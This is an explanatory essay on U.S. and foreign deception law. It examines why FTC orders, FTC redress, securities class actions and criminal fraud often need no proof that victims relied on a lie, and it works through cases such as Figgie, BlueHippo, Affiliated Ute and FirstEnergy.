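# Why deception law often does not require proof that victims relied on the deception

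## What reliance is, and who still has to prove it

Deception law is the set of rules that courts and public agencies apply to people and companies that mislead others, most often to sell them something. Its oldest part in the United States is the tort of deceit, also called fraud. A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. Judges developed the tort of deceit case by case over several centuries, as part of what lawyers call the common law. During the twentieth century, Congress and the states added statutes on share trading, advertising and consumer sales. Some of these statutes let investors and consumers sue, and others empower public agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices.

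A person who sues for deceit has to prove reliance, which means showing that they heard or read the false statement and acted because of it. Much of the newer law does not require that proof. The FTC can order a company to stop running a misleading advertisement without presenting any customer who was misled, and investors who sue as a group can recover for a lie that many of them never heard.

### The elements of deceit

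*The Place of Reliance in Fraud* (Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky, 2006) starts from a standard list of the elements of fraud that New York's highest court gave in 1996. The plaintiff, the person suing, must prove that the defendant misstated or left out a material fact, knew that the statement was false, and made it to get the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also have justifiably relied on the statement and suffered an injury. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, the defendant owes money only for the loss that justifiable reliance caused.

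A fact is material if it is likely to affect a reasonable person's decision, whereas reliance concerns the actual buyer. A lie about a car's brakes is therefore material even when the buyer wanted the car only for its parts and did not rely on the lie. Reliance is hard to apply to an omission, which is a failure to disclose a fact that the defendant ought to have disclosed, because there is no statement for the victim to rely on. Goldberg and colleagues report that some courts follow *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States*, a 1972 U.S. Supreme Court decision, and presume reliance in omission cases, while California's highest court declined to do so in 1993.

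### Awareness, and acting because of the statement

Reliance means that the plaintiff knew of the statement and acted because of it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), a suit by shareholders, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the most direct way for an investor to prove reliance is to show that he knew of the company's statement and bought or sold shares because of it.

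A buyer's awareness of a statement is a past fact that can be proved with ordinary evidence, such as a witness who heard the sales talk or a brochure the buyer kept. The buyer need not have heard the statement directly from the liar. If the owner of a company lies about its worth to an investor, and the investor repeats the lie to a friend who then buys, the friend can have relied on it.

Acting because of a statement is a different sort of fact from being aware of it. Suppose Ruth pays $9,000 for a used van after the seller texts her that a mechanic replaced the timing belt last year. That is a lie, and two months later the old belt snaps and wrecks the engine. Ruth's reply to the text shows that she saw it. But the seller's lawyer points out that she needed a van by Monday to start a delivery job, that this was the only one for sale within fifty miles, and that she never asked about the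 belt. Whether she would have bought it anyway depends on what she would have done if the seller had said nothing about the belt or had told her the truth, and he did neither. The most direct evidence is Ruth's counterfactual testimony, her own statement of what she would have done without the deception. She gives it after the engine has failed, when she has money at stake, and she may not know the answer herself. She might still have bought the van but negotiated $800 off the price.

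The Supreme Court described this difficulty in a 1988 passage repeated in *Halliburton*, writing that even an investor who can prove awareness must still "show a speculative state of facts".

Reliance is also narrower than causation. In *Rosen v. Spanierman*, a 1990 federal appeals case that Goldberg and colleagues discuss, an art dealer allegedly lied to a married couple about who had painted a picture. The wife's mother paid the $15,000 bill as an anniversary present. The lie caused her loss, because she would not have written the check without it. She still lost her fraud claim, because she had paid at her family's request and there was no evidence that she ever learned what the dealer had said about the painting.

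### Why reliance matters so much in group suits

A class action is a suit that a few named people bring on behalf of many others with the same complaint. Class certification is the court's decision to let the case proceed as a class action. A federal judge checks that the class is too large for its members to join the suit one by one, that they share some question of law or fact, that the named plaintiffs' claims are typical, and that those plaintiffs will represent the rest properly. When the class seeks damages, the judge must normally also find that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives.

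If ten thousand people bought vans after reading the same false advertisement, a court can decide once whether the advertisement was false, but it must decide separately for each buyer whether that person would have bought the van anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted that requiring direct proof of reliance from every investor would let individual issues overwhelm the common ones and so prevent certification of a class action. In *CGC Holding v. Gache* (2014), a case about loan fees, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit observed that weighing common against individual questions is regularly the greatest obstacle to certification, especially in fraud cases. For someone who lost forty dollars, a refusal to certify will usually end the matter, because the claim is too small for a lawyer to take on its own.

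### No element, a presumption or an inference

A lawyer who says that a plaintiff "need not prove reliance" may mean any of three things, which have quite different consequences for the defendant.

A claim may have no reliance element at all. The clearest example is the FTC's power to stop a practice. According to a practice outline from NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual-property lawyers, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point, and the agency need not prove actual injury. Some state consumer statutes also lack the element. In 2006, Goldberg and colleagues listed Massachusetts, New York and Illinois as states where a consumer had to prove that the deception caused the loss but not that he or she relied on it. By contrast, Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2001 that a buyer of high-octane gasoline who sued Sunoco under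 the state's consumer statute had to allege that he bought the fuel because he heard and believed the company's advertising.

Plaintiffs may have to prove reliance even when a statute does not list it as an element. The borrowers in *CGC Holding* sued under RICO, a federal racketeering statute that also allows private suits. RICO has no express reliance element, but it requires plaintiffs to show that the violation caused their injury. The borrowers' only explanation of how the lies had cost them money was that they had believed the lies, so the Tenth Circuit reasoned that they had to show reliance to prove causation.

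Under a presumption of reliance, reliance remains part of the claim, but the court treats it as shown once the plaintiff has proved certain other facts. The defendant can then offer evidence to rebut the presumption. In the Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Figgie International, Inc.* (1993), the FTC sought redress, meaning money returned to consumers through a public agency's case, for people who had bought home heat detectors. The court presumed that the buyers had relied on the company's claims because the claims were material, the company had spread them widely, and people had bought the product. Figgie offered no evidence to rebut the presumption, so it stood. Investors can also use a presumption of reliance, based on the fraud-on-the-market theory that a public lie about a company distorts its share price and so affects people who never heard the lie.

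With an inference, the plaintiff still has to prove reliance but does so from circumstances instead of direct testimony. The borrowers in *CGC Holding*, for example, had no presumption to help them. They had paid advance fees for loans that never came, to companies they said were fronts for a man with a fraud conviction and several aliases. One of them, James Medick, paid $95,950 toward a promised $4 million loan. The Tenth Circuit thought a jury could infer that every borrower who paid had believed the lender was genuine, since people would be unlikely to pay otherwise, and it upheld certification of the class against the lenders. In 2019, a federal trial court in Connecticut reasoned similarly about investors in an alleged cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme. According to *District of Connecticut Certifies Class in Cryptocurrency Mining Suit*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, no presumption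 was available, but the investors could establish reliance through proof common to the class.

When the evidence is thin, a defendant who offers no rebuttal loses under a mandatory presumption but might still win against an inference. Goldberg and Zipursky (2013) illustrate the difference with examples from accident law in *The Fraud-on-the-Market Tort*. When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury *may* infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, but it doesn't have to. When a plaintiff proves who owned the car that hit him, the jury in some states *must* presume that the driver had the owner's permission, unless the owner shows otherwise.

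In the Colorado Supreme Court case *Garcia v. Medved Chevrolet, Inc.* (2011), car buyers said that a group of dealerships had charged them for extras, such as pinstriping and truck-bed liners, that the dealers never installed or disclosed only through an obscure cross-reference in a stack of closing papers. The buyers argued that a court could infer from the standard forms that the paperwork had misled everyone who paid. Failing that, they wanted a presumption, which would have required the dealers to show that the forms had not caused the loss. The court accepted that common circumstances can support an inference for a whole class. But it also held that the dealers could answer with individual evidence, such as what salespeople and customers had discussed face to face. It sent the case back because the trial judge had certified the classes without weighing that evidence.

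How much a presumption changes the law depends on what evidence can rebut it. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that some presumptions help courts apply an existing rule more accurately, while others replace the rule but are presented as being only about evidence. For instance, many courts presume that an injured user would have read and obeyed a safety warning if the manufacturer had printed one. Manufacturers do rebut this, often by getting the user to admit under oath to never reading labels, so the case still depends on what this user would have done. By contrast, many states conclusively presume that a child below a certain age was not careless. No evidence can rebut that presumption, so it effectively creates a new rule that small children are not liable for carelessness.

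### What each kind of case requires

Five common kinds of case differ as follows. An efficient market, in the row on investors, is one whose prices reflect public information.

| Kind of case | Who sues | What they seek | What they must show about reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deceit suit | The deceived person | Damages, or cancellation of the deal | Awareness of the statement, and a justifiable decision to act because of it |
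| FTC order to stop a practice | The FTC, in its own proceeding | An order governing future conduct | Nothing; the practice need only be likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point |
| FTC redress | The FTC, on behalf of consumers | Refunds or other compensation | No buyer-by-buyer proof; courts presume reliance after material misstatements, wide circulation and purchases, and the defendant may rebut |
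| Investors' class action | A few investors, for all who traded in the period | Damages | Reliance, which courts presume if the misstatement was public and material, the market was efficient, and the investor traded before the truth came out; the defendant may rebut |
| Consumer class action | A few buyers, for all buyers | Usually damages | Depends on the statute: in some states only that the deception caused the loss, in others reliance, which a court may infer from circumstances common to the class |

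### Two views of what reliance is for

These differences reflect a disagreement about why a plaintiff should have to prove reliance at all. On one view, reliance is a kind of evidence that the lie caused the loss, and other evidence that shows this equally well can replace it. The Supreme Court took this view in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, the 1988 decision that created the investors' presumption. The Court said that reliance supplies the causal link between a misrepresentation and an injury, and that there is "more than one way to demonstrate the causal connection". If that is right, a movement in a share price can replace an investor's testimony, and may be better evidence.

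The rival view is that reliance is part of what makes a lie a wrong to a particular person. For Goldberg and Zipursky, deceit is the wrong of tricking someone into a decision, and a plaintiff must be able to say to the defendant, "You tricked me!" The mother who paid for the painting could prove her exact loss and trace it to the dealer's lie, but on this view better evidence of either would not have helped her, because the dealer tricked somebody else. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that legislatures and courts can recognize other wrongs, such as distorting a market or misleading the public, and let people sue over them without proving reliance. But they reject the claim that such a suit is still a suit for deceit, only with an easier way of proving it.

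## The regulator's position: a practice is unlawful if it is likely to mislead

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful. The Act does not define "deceptive", and for decades lawyers had to infer its meaning from FTC decisions and court rulings. In October 1983, after an inquiry from a House committee, the FTC (1983) summarized its position in a letter that lawyers call the Policy Statement on Deception. It would find deception in a representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment". The FTC adopted the same wording the next year in a contested case, *In the Matter of Cliffdale Associates, Inc., et al* (1984), against the sellers of a valve that supposedly saved gasoline.

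### The elements of the likely-to-mislead test

The FTC must first find a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. If a claim is express, its words establish its meaning. If it is implied, the FTC usually determines its meaning from the overall impression of the advertisement. A Listerine label, for example, placed the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the two together conveyed that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. When the meaning is unclear from the advertisement alone, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a survey, expert opinion or consumer testimony. It once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made them.

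Omissions are easier to handle under this standard than under a rule that requires reliance. The FTC asks whether the seller's silence would leave a typical buyer with a false expectation. Someone who pays close to list price for a late-model used car is likely to assume that nobody has used it in a way that would badly reduce its value. A dealer who knows otherwise and keeps quiet can violate the Act without saying anything untrue.

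A seller can also break the law even when buyers learn the truth before they pay. The FTC has found deception where a salesperson lied about the purpose of a first visit but revealed the real purpose before the sale. A customer who then signed would have trouble suing for deceit, because she no longer believed the lie when she bought.

The practice must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. The FTC gave an example of an unreasonable reading in a 1963 decision. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American bakery does not deceive the public by using the name. The FTC also does not usually pursue obvious exaggeration or claims about taste. When a seller aims at a particular group, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would respond. It judges an advertisement offering a cure to terminally ill people by the advertisement's likely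 effect on a terminally ill person, and a drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know.

A reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and the FTC will act if a practice misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) reviews past cases to see how small that minority could be. In a 1952 case about an arthritis remedy, the FTC thought that 9 percent of the people surveyed would have been enough. In a 1964 case about price tags on watches, the figure was 14 percent. Firestone defended its tire advertisements in 1972 with a survey in which 85 percent of people had not understood them to make the claims at issue, but it still lost. A federal appeals court was reluctant to overturn a finding against an advertisement that misled 10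 or 15 percent of the public. In later cases the figures were typically higher, such as 62 to 65 percent in a case against Sun Oil.

The advertising industry objected to the low figures. In a study funded by an association of advertising agencies, Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed short television clips to 2,700 people in twelve shopping malls and asked them to judge six statements about each clip true or false. About thirty percent of the answers were wrong. Preston and Richards understood the sponsors to be arguing that people misunderstand about thirty percent of everything, so an advertiser should answer only for confusion above that level. But the thirty percent is an error rate over many true-or-false questions, some of which people presumably guessed, whereas the Firestone figure is the share of people who took particular claims from particular advertisements. A high general error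 rate does not show that people got the false belief from something other than those advertisements.

Finally, the misleading point must be material, which for the FTC means likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct toward it. The FTC generally presumes materiality or infers it in these situations:

- The seller made the claim expressly. Companies rarely pay to advertise things that buyers do not care about.
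- The seller knew, or should have known, that the claim was false or that an ordinary buyer would need the missing information.
- There is evidence that the seller intended to make an implied claim.
- The claim or omission significantly involves health, safety or another matter that would concern a reasonable buyer.
- The information concerns a central characteristic of the product, such as its purpose, whether it works or what it costs. Here the presumption depends on the facts.

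Claims about durability, performance, warranties and quality are also likely to be material. In other cases the FTC may need evidence that buyers care about the claim, such as a survey, credible testimony or a price difference. If Anacin costs much more than plain aspirin, its buyers are probably paying for the special painkiller they think it contains. A seller can always offer evidence to rebut a presumption of materiality.

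### Why the FTC treats materiality and likely injury as one concept

The FTC calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". It considers a consumer injured if he would have chosen differently without the deception. If a deceptive claim is material, consumers are likely to have chosen differently without it, so injury is also likely.

Buyers can be injured in this sense even if the product is no worse than the alternatives. Suppose a company sells blankets as Vermont wool when the wool comes from somewhere else, and the blankets are as warm as any others. Buyers who wanted Vermont wool still did not get what they chose. The FTC does not ask whether such preferences are sensible. It also regards the honest seller of Vermont wool as a victim, because the lie diverted customers who preferred that seller's blankets.

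Like reliance, this definition depends on whether the buyer would have chosen differently. But the FTC considers reasonable consumers in general, and only has to find that a different choice was likely. In a deceit suit over Ruth's van, a court would have to decide what Ruth herself would have done if the seller hadn't lied about the timing belt. The FTC would ask whether a new timing belt matters to people who buy used vans, and would presume that it does because the seller made the claim expressly.

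That reasoning is enough for an order about future conduct, which requires only that injury be likely. It doesn't show that any particular past buyer lost anything, so the FTC needs to show more when it asks a court for refunds.

### The older test: a capacity to deceive

Courts had accepted long before 1983 that the FTC could win without producing a deceived customer. The Second Circuit's *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944) concerned a make-up foundation called Rejuvenescence Cream. The company promised in its advertisements that the cream would give skin the texture of youth. Two medical experts testified that nothing known to medicine could restore youth to aging skin. Neither had used the cream, and the company would not disclose its formula.

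No customer testified, and the company argued that no straight-thinking person could have believed the claim. The court answered that the Act protects the whole public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The FTC had to show only that the advertising had a capacity to deceive. The court accepted the testimony of one of the experts, a dermatologist whose work brought him into contact with buyers, about what they took "rejuvenescence" to mean.

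There may have been no victims in the Seventh Circuit case *Montgomery Ward & Co., Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (1967). The retailer advertised guarantees without conditions, but the certificates that came with the goods contained many. For example, the guarantee on a rebuilt engine applied only if an authorized installer fitted the engine and the customer returned for a check at 500 miles. Montgomery Ward said that it always honored the guarantees as advertised. The FTC's hearing examiner dismissed the complaint because there was no evidence that any customer had made a claim or that the company had refused one.

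The FTC overruled the examiner, with two commissioners dissenting. The court sided with the FTC, although it had no reason to doubt Montgomery Ward's word. Comparing the advertisements with the certificates was enough to show a capacity to deceive, and the company then had to show that it had not deceived prospective customers. The court was concerned that a customer holding a limited certificate would probably not insist on the broader promise she once saw in a newspaper. If she never makes a claim, the company never has to refuse one, so a clean record of honored claims proves little. A money-back policy was no defense either, because otherwise a company with one could advertise anything it liked.

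### Whether the 1983 Statement raised the burden

Two commissioners, Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey, dissented from the 1983 Statement. A case about land sales in west Texas brought to court a dispute over whether the Statement had made deception harder to prove. The sellers had bought one tract for about $27 an acre and sold parcels of it for $600 to $700 an acre, promoting them as a safe investment. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint under the old test. The FTC reversed his decision under the new test, and the sellers complained that the agency had changed the rules too late for them to respond.

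In *Southwest Sunsites, Inc. v. F.T.C.* (1986), the Ninth Circuit rejected that complaint because it found that the new test was narrower than the old one and fell entirely within it. The new test required deception to be probable rather than just possible, and the FTC had to consider consumers acting reasonably rather than any consumers. The new test also covered only deceptions likely to injure a reasonable consumer who relied on them, while the old one covered points that a consumer might have thought important.

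The sellers then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The *Brief for the Federal Trade Commission in Opposition* (1986) described the Statement as merely a synthesis of earlier decisions. The sellers had argued that, under the new test, they could have won by showing that their claims did not change what buyers did. The government's lawyers replied that this was a misreading, because the FTC was concerned with the risk of harm, not actual injury or reliance.

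The Ninth Circuit could reject the complaint about notice by finding that anyone who had defended against the broad test had also defended against the narrow one. The FTC's lawyers had an interest in playing down the change. Compared with the older cases, the change looks real but modest. The 1983 wording gives less protection to the merely credulous than *Charles of the Ritz* did. But the FTC had already declined in 1963 to protect the few people who might believe that all Danish pastry is made in Denmark, and after 1983 it continued to protect significant minorities and vulnerable audiences. The FTC might well have won *Charles of the Ritz* under the newer wording, because the dermatologist had also testified about what the average woman might believe. Preston and Richards thought that the methods for measuring deceptiveness would stay the same. Under either wording, the FTC can win without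 showing that anyone relied on the claim.

### The reasons for the rule

The oldest reason is prevention. In a 1963 case against Sterling Drug, which Preston and Richards quote, the Second Circuit said that a test of likely deception best serves the Act's preventive purpose. If the FTC had to prove that people had relied on a lie, it could act only after they had been deceived. The delay would be worst where victims find out late or never. For instance, a family that trusts an inadequate fire alarm may discover the problem only in a fire.

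The FTC also acts for the public, whereas a plaintiff in a deceit suit seeks compensation for a wrong done to him. An order to stop a practice awards no money, so a court does not have to check whether a particular person relied on the deception. The Seventh Circuit observed in *Montgomery Ward* that the agency may not use its powers to vindicate private rights. It added that a company that advertises deceptively gains an unfair advantage over competitors that obey the law, and those competitors can suffer whether or not any particular customer can prove reliance.

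When the FTC asks for money, courts stress the cost of proving that each consumer relied on the deception. In *FTC v. Kitco of Nevada*, a 1985 trial-court decision that the Ninth Circuit quoted with approval in *Figgie*, the judge wrote that requiring proof of each consumer's subjective reliance would thwart large redress actions. In a later case about computers sold on installments, the FTC sought about $14 million for 55,892 customers, or roughly $250 each. Taking testimony from all of them could easily have used up much of the money. The testimony might also have been weak evidence, since people may not know whether they were misled.

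These reasons are stronger for orders than for refunds. Prevention and the public interest justify an order to stop, which mainly takes away the seller's chance to repeat a misleading claim. Even such an order can be expensive for the seller. The makers of Rejuvenescence Cream, for example, could no longer advertise under that name. Refunds for past sales may deter other sellers, but they come too late to prevent the original harm. The main argument for not requiring individual proof is then its cost, which is no reason to believe that the buyers actually relied on the claim, so a court has to get that reason from the presumption of reliance.

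### Working out the money: the heat detectors in *Figgie*

Figgie's Vanguard heat detectors were mechanical alarms in which a fuse melted at a set temperature and released a spring. In the mid-1970s, fire-safety experts lit a series of test fires and found that heat detectors reacted far too late. In one series, heat detectors of another type did not sound at all in 14 of 37 fires. On average they sounded 2.2 minutes after smoke, fumes or heat had made escape difficult, while smoke detectors sounded 18.6 minutes before that point. Figgie's detectors were considerably slower still in a second series, and the company knew of the results.

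Its distributors nevertheless visited people at home and recommended four or five heat detectors for every smoke detector. They showed slides prepared by Figgie, and they often lit a candle inside a cardboard house with a tissue-paper roof and held a detector above it. The alarm went off before the paper scorched. But the cardboard walls funneled hot air straight onto the fuse, which would happen in a real fire only by luck. Distributors asked customers who bought fewer detectors than recommended to sign a form acknowledging that they had only partial protection.

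The FTC ordered Figgie to stop these practices and, once that order was final, sued for redress under Section 19 of the Act. Section 19 requires the FTC to satisfy a court that a reasonable person in the circumstances would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Because the test concerns a hypothetical reasonable person, the innocent intentions of Figgie's marketing chief were no defense. The Ninth Circuit also read the section to require proof that the practices had injured consumers. Figgie therefore argued that only customers who could prove reliance should receive anything.

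The court thought that Figgie was wrong on the facts as well as the law. Customers had bought four or five heat detectors for every smoke detector, the ratio that the sales materials recommended. The FTC did not need proof that each customer relied on the materials, because it was entitled to a presumption of reliance, which Figgie did nothing to rebut.

The sales ratio is fairly good circumstantial evidence that buyers relied on the false claims. The 1978 fire-safety standard called for smoke detectors on every level of a home and mentioned heat detectors only as an optional addition, so few people would have chosen four or five heat detectors for every smoke detector on their own. But the ratio cannot identify which buyers would have bought heat detectors anyway, or separate the effect of the false claims from that of a persistent salesperson in the home.

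During the period the case covered, consumers bought 293,824 detectors at about $170 each, for a total of $49.95 million. The $170 was an average from 127 complaint letters that customers sent to the FTC. Figgie objected that the letters were hearsay, meaning statements by people who had not testified in court. The court admitted them, reasoning that unrelated customers who reported similar experiences had no motive to lie about the price. People who paid more may have been more likely to complain, but Figgie offered no evidence of a different figure.

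Figgie had received only $7.59 million, which the court called "gross revenues" in one place and "profits" in another. Much of what consumers paid went to independent distributors, who bought the detectors from Figgie and set their own markups. Figgie objected that it would have to pay back money it had never received. The court replied that Section 19 allows damages as well as the return of gains, and that Figgie had designed and supervised the sales presentations that caused the loss.

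The trial judge used the two sums as the minimum and maximum Figgie would have to pay. Figgie had to put $7.59 million into a fund to give customers with valid claims full refunds with interest. If the claims came to more, Figgie had to add money, up to a total of $49.95 million. If they came to less, the FTC could spend the rest on corrective advertising or give it to nonprofit groups working on fire safety.

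The Ninth Circuit struck down the donations because Section 19 authorizes redress and forbids punitive damages, and Figgie's sales methods had not wronged the nonprofit groups. The court allowed corrective advertising because the section expressly permits public notification. Any money left over had to go back to Figgie. If customers claimed refunds on 20,000 detectors at $170 each, for example, Figgie would pay $3.4 million, plus interest and the cost of advertising and running the fund, and get back the rest of its $7.59 million. The presumption thus determined how much Figgie might have to pay, but the actual amount depended on how many people claimed refunds.

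Figgie also objected to full refunds because the FTC itself had found that heat detectors have some value. The court compared the company to a merchant who sells rhinestones as diamonds. It reasoned that his customers should be able to get all their money back, not just the difference in value, because they might not have bought the rhinestones at all if he had told them the truth. The court held that "the fraud in the selling, not the value of the thing sold" entitled customers to refunds. Critics can reply that full refunds overcompensate people who got some use from the product.

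The court saw no windfall in the refunds, because buyers would first see advertising that corrected the false claims, and those who still wanted their detectors could keep them. This restores some of the individual inquiry that the presumption removed, since each buyer decides, knowing the truth, whether to ask for the money. But the court did not require buyers to prove, as plaintiffs in deceit suits must, that they had relied on the false claims. Someone who would have bought the detectors anyway might still claim the refund because they preferred $170 to an old alarm.

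### A smaller omission: *BlueHippo*

In *FTC v. Bluehippo et al* (2014), the Second Circuit applied the same reasoning to a company that sold computers on installments to people with poor credit. A customer who made thirteen consecutive payments and signed a financing contract was supposed to receive a computer and pay off the balance later. A customer who missed a payment could keep paying on layaway or convert the money into credit at BlueHippo's online store. BlueHippo did not say at the time of sale that the credit would not cover shipping, handling or tax, or that customers could place only one order at a time.

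BlueHippo had settled an earlier case with the FTC in 2008. According to the FTC, the company agreed to pay up to $5 million in redress and to change how it did business. The settlement became a court order, which required BlueHippo to disclose all material refund terms before taking any money. In 2009, the FTC asked the court to hold the company in contempt for disobeying the order.

The trial judge found contempt but awarded only $609,856, based on 677 orders from customers who had qualified for a computer and received neither a computer nor store merchandise. The FTC wanted $14.06 million for all 55,892 customers who had paid something and received nothing. The Second Circuit told the judge to reconsider. He had to presume reliance and start from the company's gross receipts if the FTC proved that the misstatements or omissions were of a kind reasonable people usually rely on, that they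 were widely disseminated, and that customers made purchases. The defendants could then prove that certain amounts should be deducted.

*FTC is entitled to presumption of reliance in enforcing consent order* (Tushnet, 2015) summarizes the trial court's ruling after the case returned. The defendants argued that the FTC had not shown that BlueHippo actually charged many customers for shipping, handling or tax. The court answered that the injury occurred when customers made their first payment, believing it carried essentially no risk because they would end up with either a computer or store goods. Even if few people paid the extra charges, those charges might have deterred customers with little cash from using their credit, and the FTC had evidence that this had happened. The court therefore applied the presumption of reliance and started its calculation from gross receipts.

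The starting figure was now about 23 times the original award, so it matters a good deal whether the presumption fits the facts. People plausibly bought alarms because they were told the alarms would save their lives, but it is harder to believe that all 55,892 BlueHippo customers would have refused to sign up had they known that store credit did not cover shipping. Some may have cared only about the computer, and some may have stopped paying for unrelated reasons. A defendant proving this customer by customer faces the same expense that the presumption spares the FTC.

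### The route to redress after *AMG Capital*

Courts developed much of this law under Section 13(b) of the Act, which lets the FTC go directly to federal court for an injunction. For decades, they read the section as allowing refunds too. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize awards of money. The decision took away the FTC's most direct way to obtain refunds, but it did not concern reliance and left the reasoning behind the presumption unchanged.

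The FTC can still use Section 19, as it did against Figgie. But unless the seller has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency must first obtain a final order of its own and then show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. This can be slow. The FTC filed its complaint against Figgie in May 1983, and the two sides were still arguing about refunds in 1993.

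The FTC can also seek compensation through contempt when a company disobeys an existing order. The Second Circuit allowed this in *BlueHippo*, partly on the view that Section 13 authorizes redress for consumers, which is hard to maintain after *AMG*. But the court also relied on judges' general power to make a party in contempt compensate the people it harmed, and *AMG* did not concern that power.

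### Foreign regulators, prosecutors and the SEC

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers practices that are likely to deceive the average consumer and likely to cause a decision about a purchase that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Like a reliance requirement, this test concerns whether the deception affects a decision, but it requires only a likely effect on an average person. Canada's Competition Act prohibits representations to the public that are false or misleading on a material point, and it expressly removes any need to prove that someone was deceived or misled.

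Federal prosecutors in the United States do not have to prove reliance either. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that mail, wire and bank fraud require a material falsehood. It also explained that justifiable reliance and damages are not elements of those crimes, because Congress prohibited the scheme to defraud and not just the completed fraud. A person who knowingly mails a thousand fake invoices to collect money he is not owed can be guilty even if every recipient throws the invoice away.

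Proving loss is different from proving reliance. An investor may buy shares because of a lie and still make money when the price rises for other reasons. Another investor may never hear the lie but lose money because it inflated the price he paid. *Sripetch v. SEC*, a 2026 Supreme Court case, concerned whether the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, must show that investors lost money before a court can make a wrongdoer give up his profits.

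## Investors who never heard the lie: presumed reliance in securities cases

Investors who sue over securities fraud usually do so under Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule forbids material misstatements, statements that mislead by omitting something material, and fraudulent schemes in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. Neither the Act nor the rule expressly lets investors sue over a violation of the rule, but federal courts have allowed such suits since the 1940s.

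The investor must prove a material misstatement or omission, a guilty state of mind, a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, a financial loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss. This causal link is a separate requirement from reliance.

Courts presume reliance in two situations. The defendant either kept silent about something he had a duty to disclose or lied in public about a company whose shares trade in an efficient market.

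### Silence about a higher price

The presumption of reliance in cases of silence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States*. Congress had passed a law in 1954 to divide the property of the Ute tribe in Utah between two groups, which the law called "full-blood" and "mixed-blood" members. Oil, gas and mineral rights were hard to divide, so a corporation managed the mixed-blood members' interest in them. Each of these 490 members received ten shares. The share certificates carried a warning that nobody could determine the shares' future value and that the owner should not sell, but a bank kept the certificates, so owners had little chance of seeing it.

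John Gale and Verl Haslem, assistant managers at a branch of the bank, prepared the papers when members sold to outsiders. They also held standing orders from outside buyers, took commissions and gratuities for arranging sales, and bought 113 shares themselves. Members received between $300 and $700 a share, sometimes paid with a used car, while outsiders traded the shares among themselves for $500 to $700. In July 1964, Gale bought five shares from a member named Glen Reed at $350 each and sold them in August for $530 each.

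The appeals court had held the two men liable only for certain sales, because it required evidence that the sellers had relied on a misrepresentation. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Gale and Haslem had developed a market in the shares, so they had a duty to tell sellers that the men stood to gain from the sales and that outsiders were paying more. In a case "involving primarily a failure to disclose", the sellers only had to show that a reasonable investor might have considered the withheld facts important, without positive proof of reliance.

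A seller with no statement to point to can only say what she would have done if the banker had told her about the higher price. Reed's answer is easy to guess because the hidden fact was the price itself, and even a seller in urgent need of cash would rather have $530 than $350. The answer would be harder to guess if Gale had paid the full market price and hidden only his commission, since some members might have sold on the same terms anyway. The rule covers both situations as long as the hidden fact is material.

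In its 1972 opinion, the Supreme Court did not call this rule a presumption or explain how a defendant could defeat it. The Court later described it as a rebuttable presumption.

### How the Sixth Circuit confined the omission rule

Anyone who lies also fails to disclose the truth, so a plaintiff can describe almost any lie as an omission. Investors have a reason to do so, because the presumption of reliance for omissions does not require them to prove that the shares traded in an efficient market. The Sixth Circuit tried to stop plaintiffs from doing this in *In re FirstEnergy Corporation Securities Litigation* (2025).

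FirstEnergy is an Ohio electricity company. According to the investors' complaint, it paid about $60 million to the Speaker of the Ohio House, the state's chief utilities regulator and others in exchange for a law worth about $2 billion to the company. Prosecutors charged the Speaker in July 2020, and FirstEnergy's shares lost almost 35 percent of their value in two days. The trial judge certified a class of investors in 2023. He applied the presumption from *Affiliated Ute* because he thought the company's statements had done harm mainly through what they left out.

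In August 2025, the Sixth Circuit ruled that he had applied the wrong presumption. It accepted that a "mixed" case, with both misstatements and omissions, can qualify if it is primarily about omissions. A judge must follow two steps to decide whether it is.

The judge first sorts the allegations into misrepresentations and omissions. A half-truth, which is a true statement that leaves out something critical, counts as a misrepresentation. In an example the Sixth Circuit borrowed from a 2024 Supreme Court decision, a child who eats a whole cake and says nothing has made a pure omission, while a child who tells his parents that he had dessert has told a half-truth. FirstEnergy's statement that it was pursuing "legislative or regulatory solutions" for its power plants was a half-truth because it did not mention the bribes. Its list of business risks was also a half-truth because it included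 weather and cyberattacks but not the bribery. Vague corporate statements about integrity and trust also count as misrepresentations.

The judge then looks at the case as a whole. It is primarily about misrepresentations, and the omission presumption is unavailable, if any one of these four factors is present:

- The alleged omissions are only the reverse of the misrepresentations. For example, a company says that it obeys the law, and the "omission" is that it doesn't.
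- It is practically possible to prove reliance by pointing to a misrepresentation and connecting it to the injury.
- The claims are mostly about misrepresentations.
- The omissions would have had no effect without the misrepresentations.

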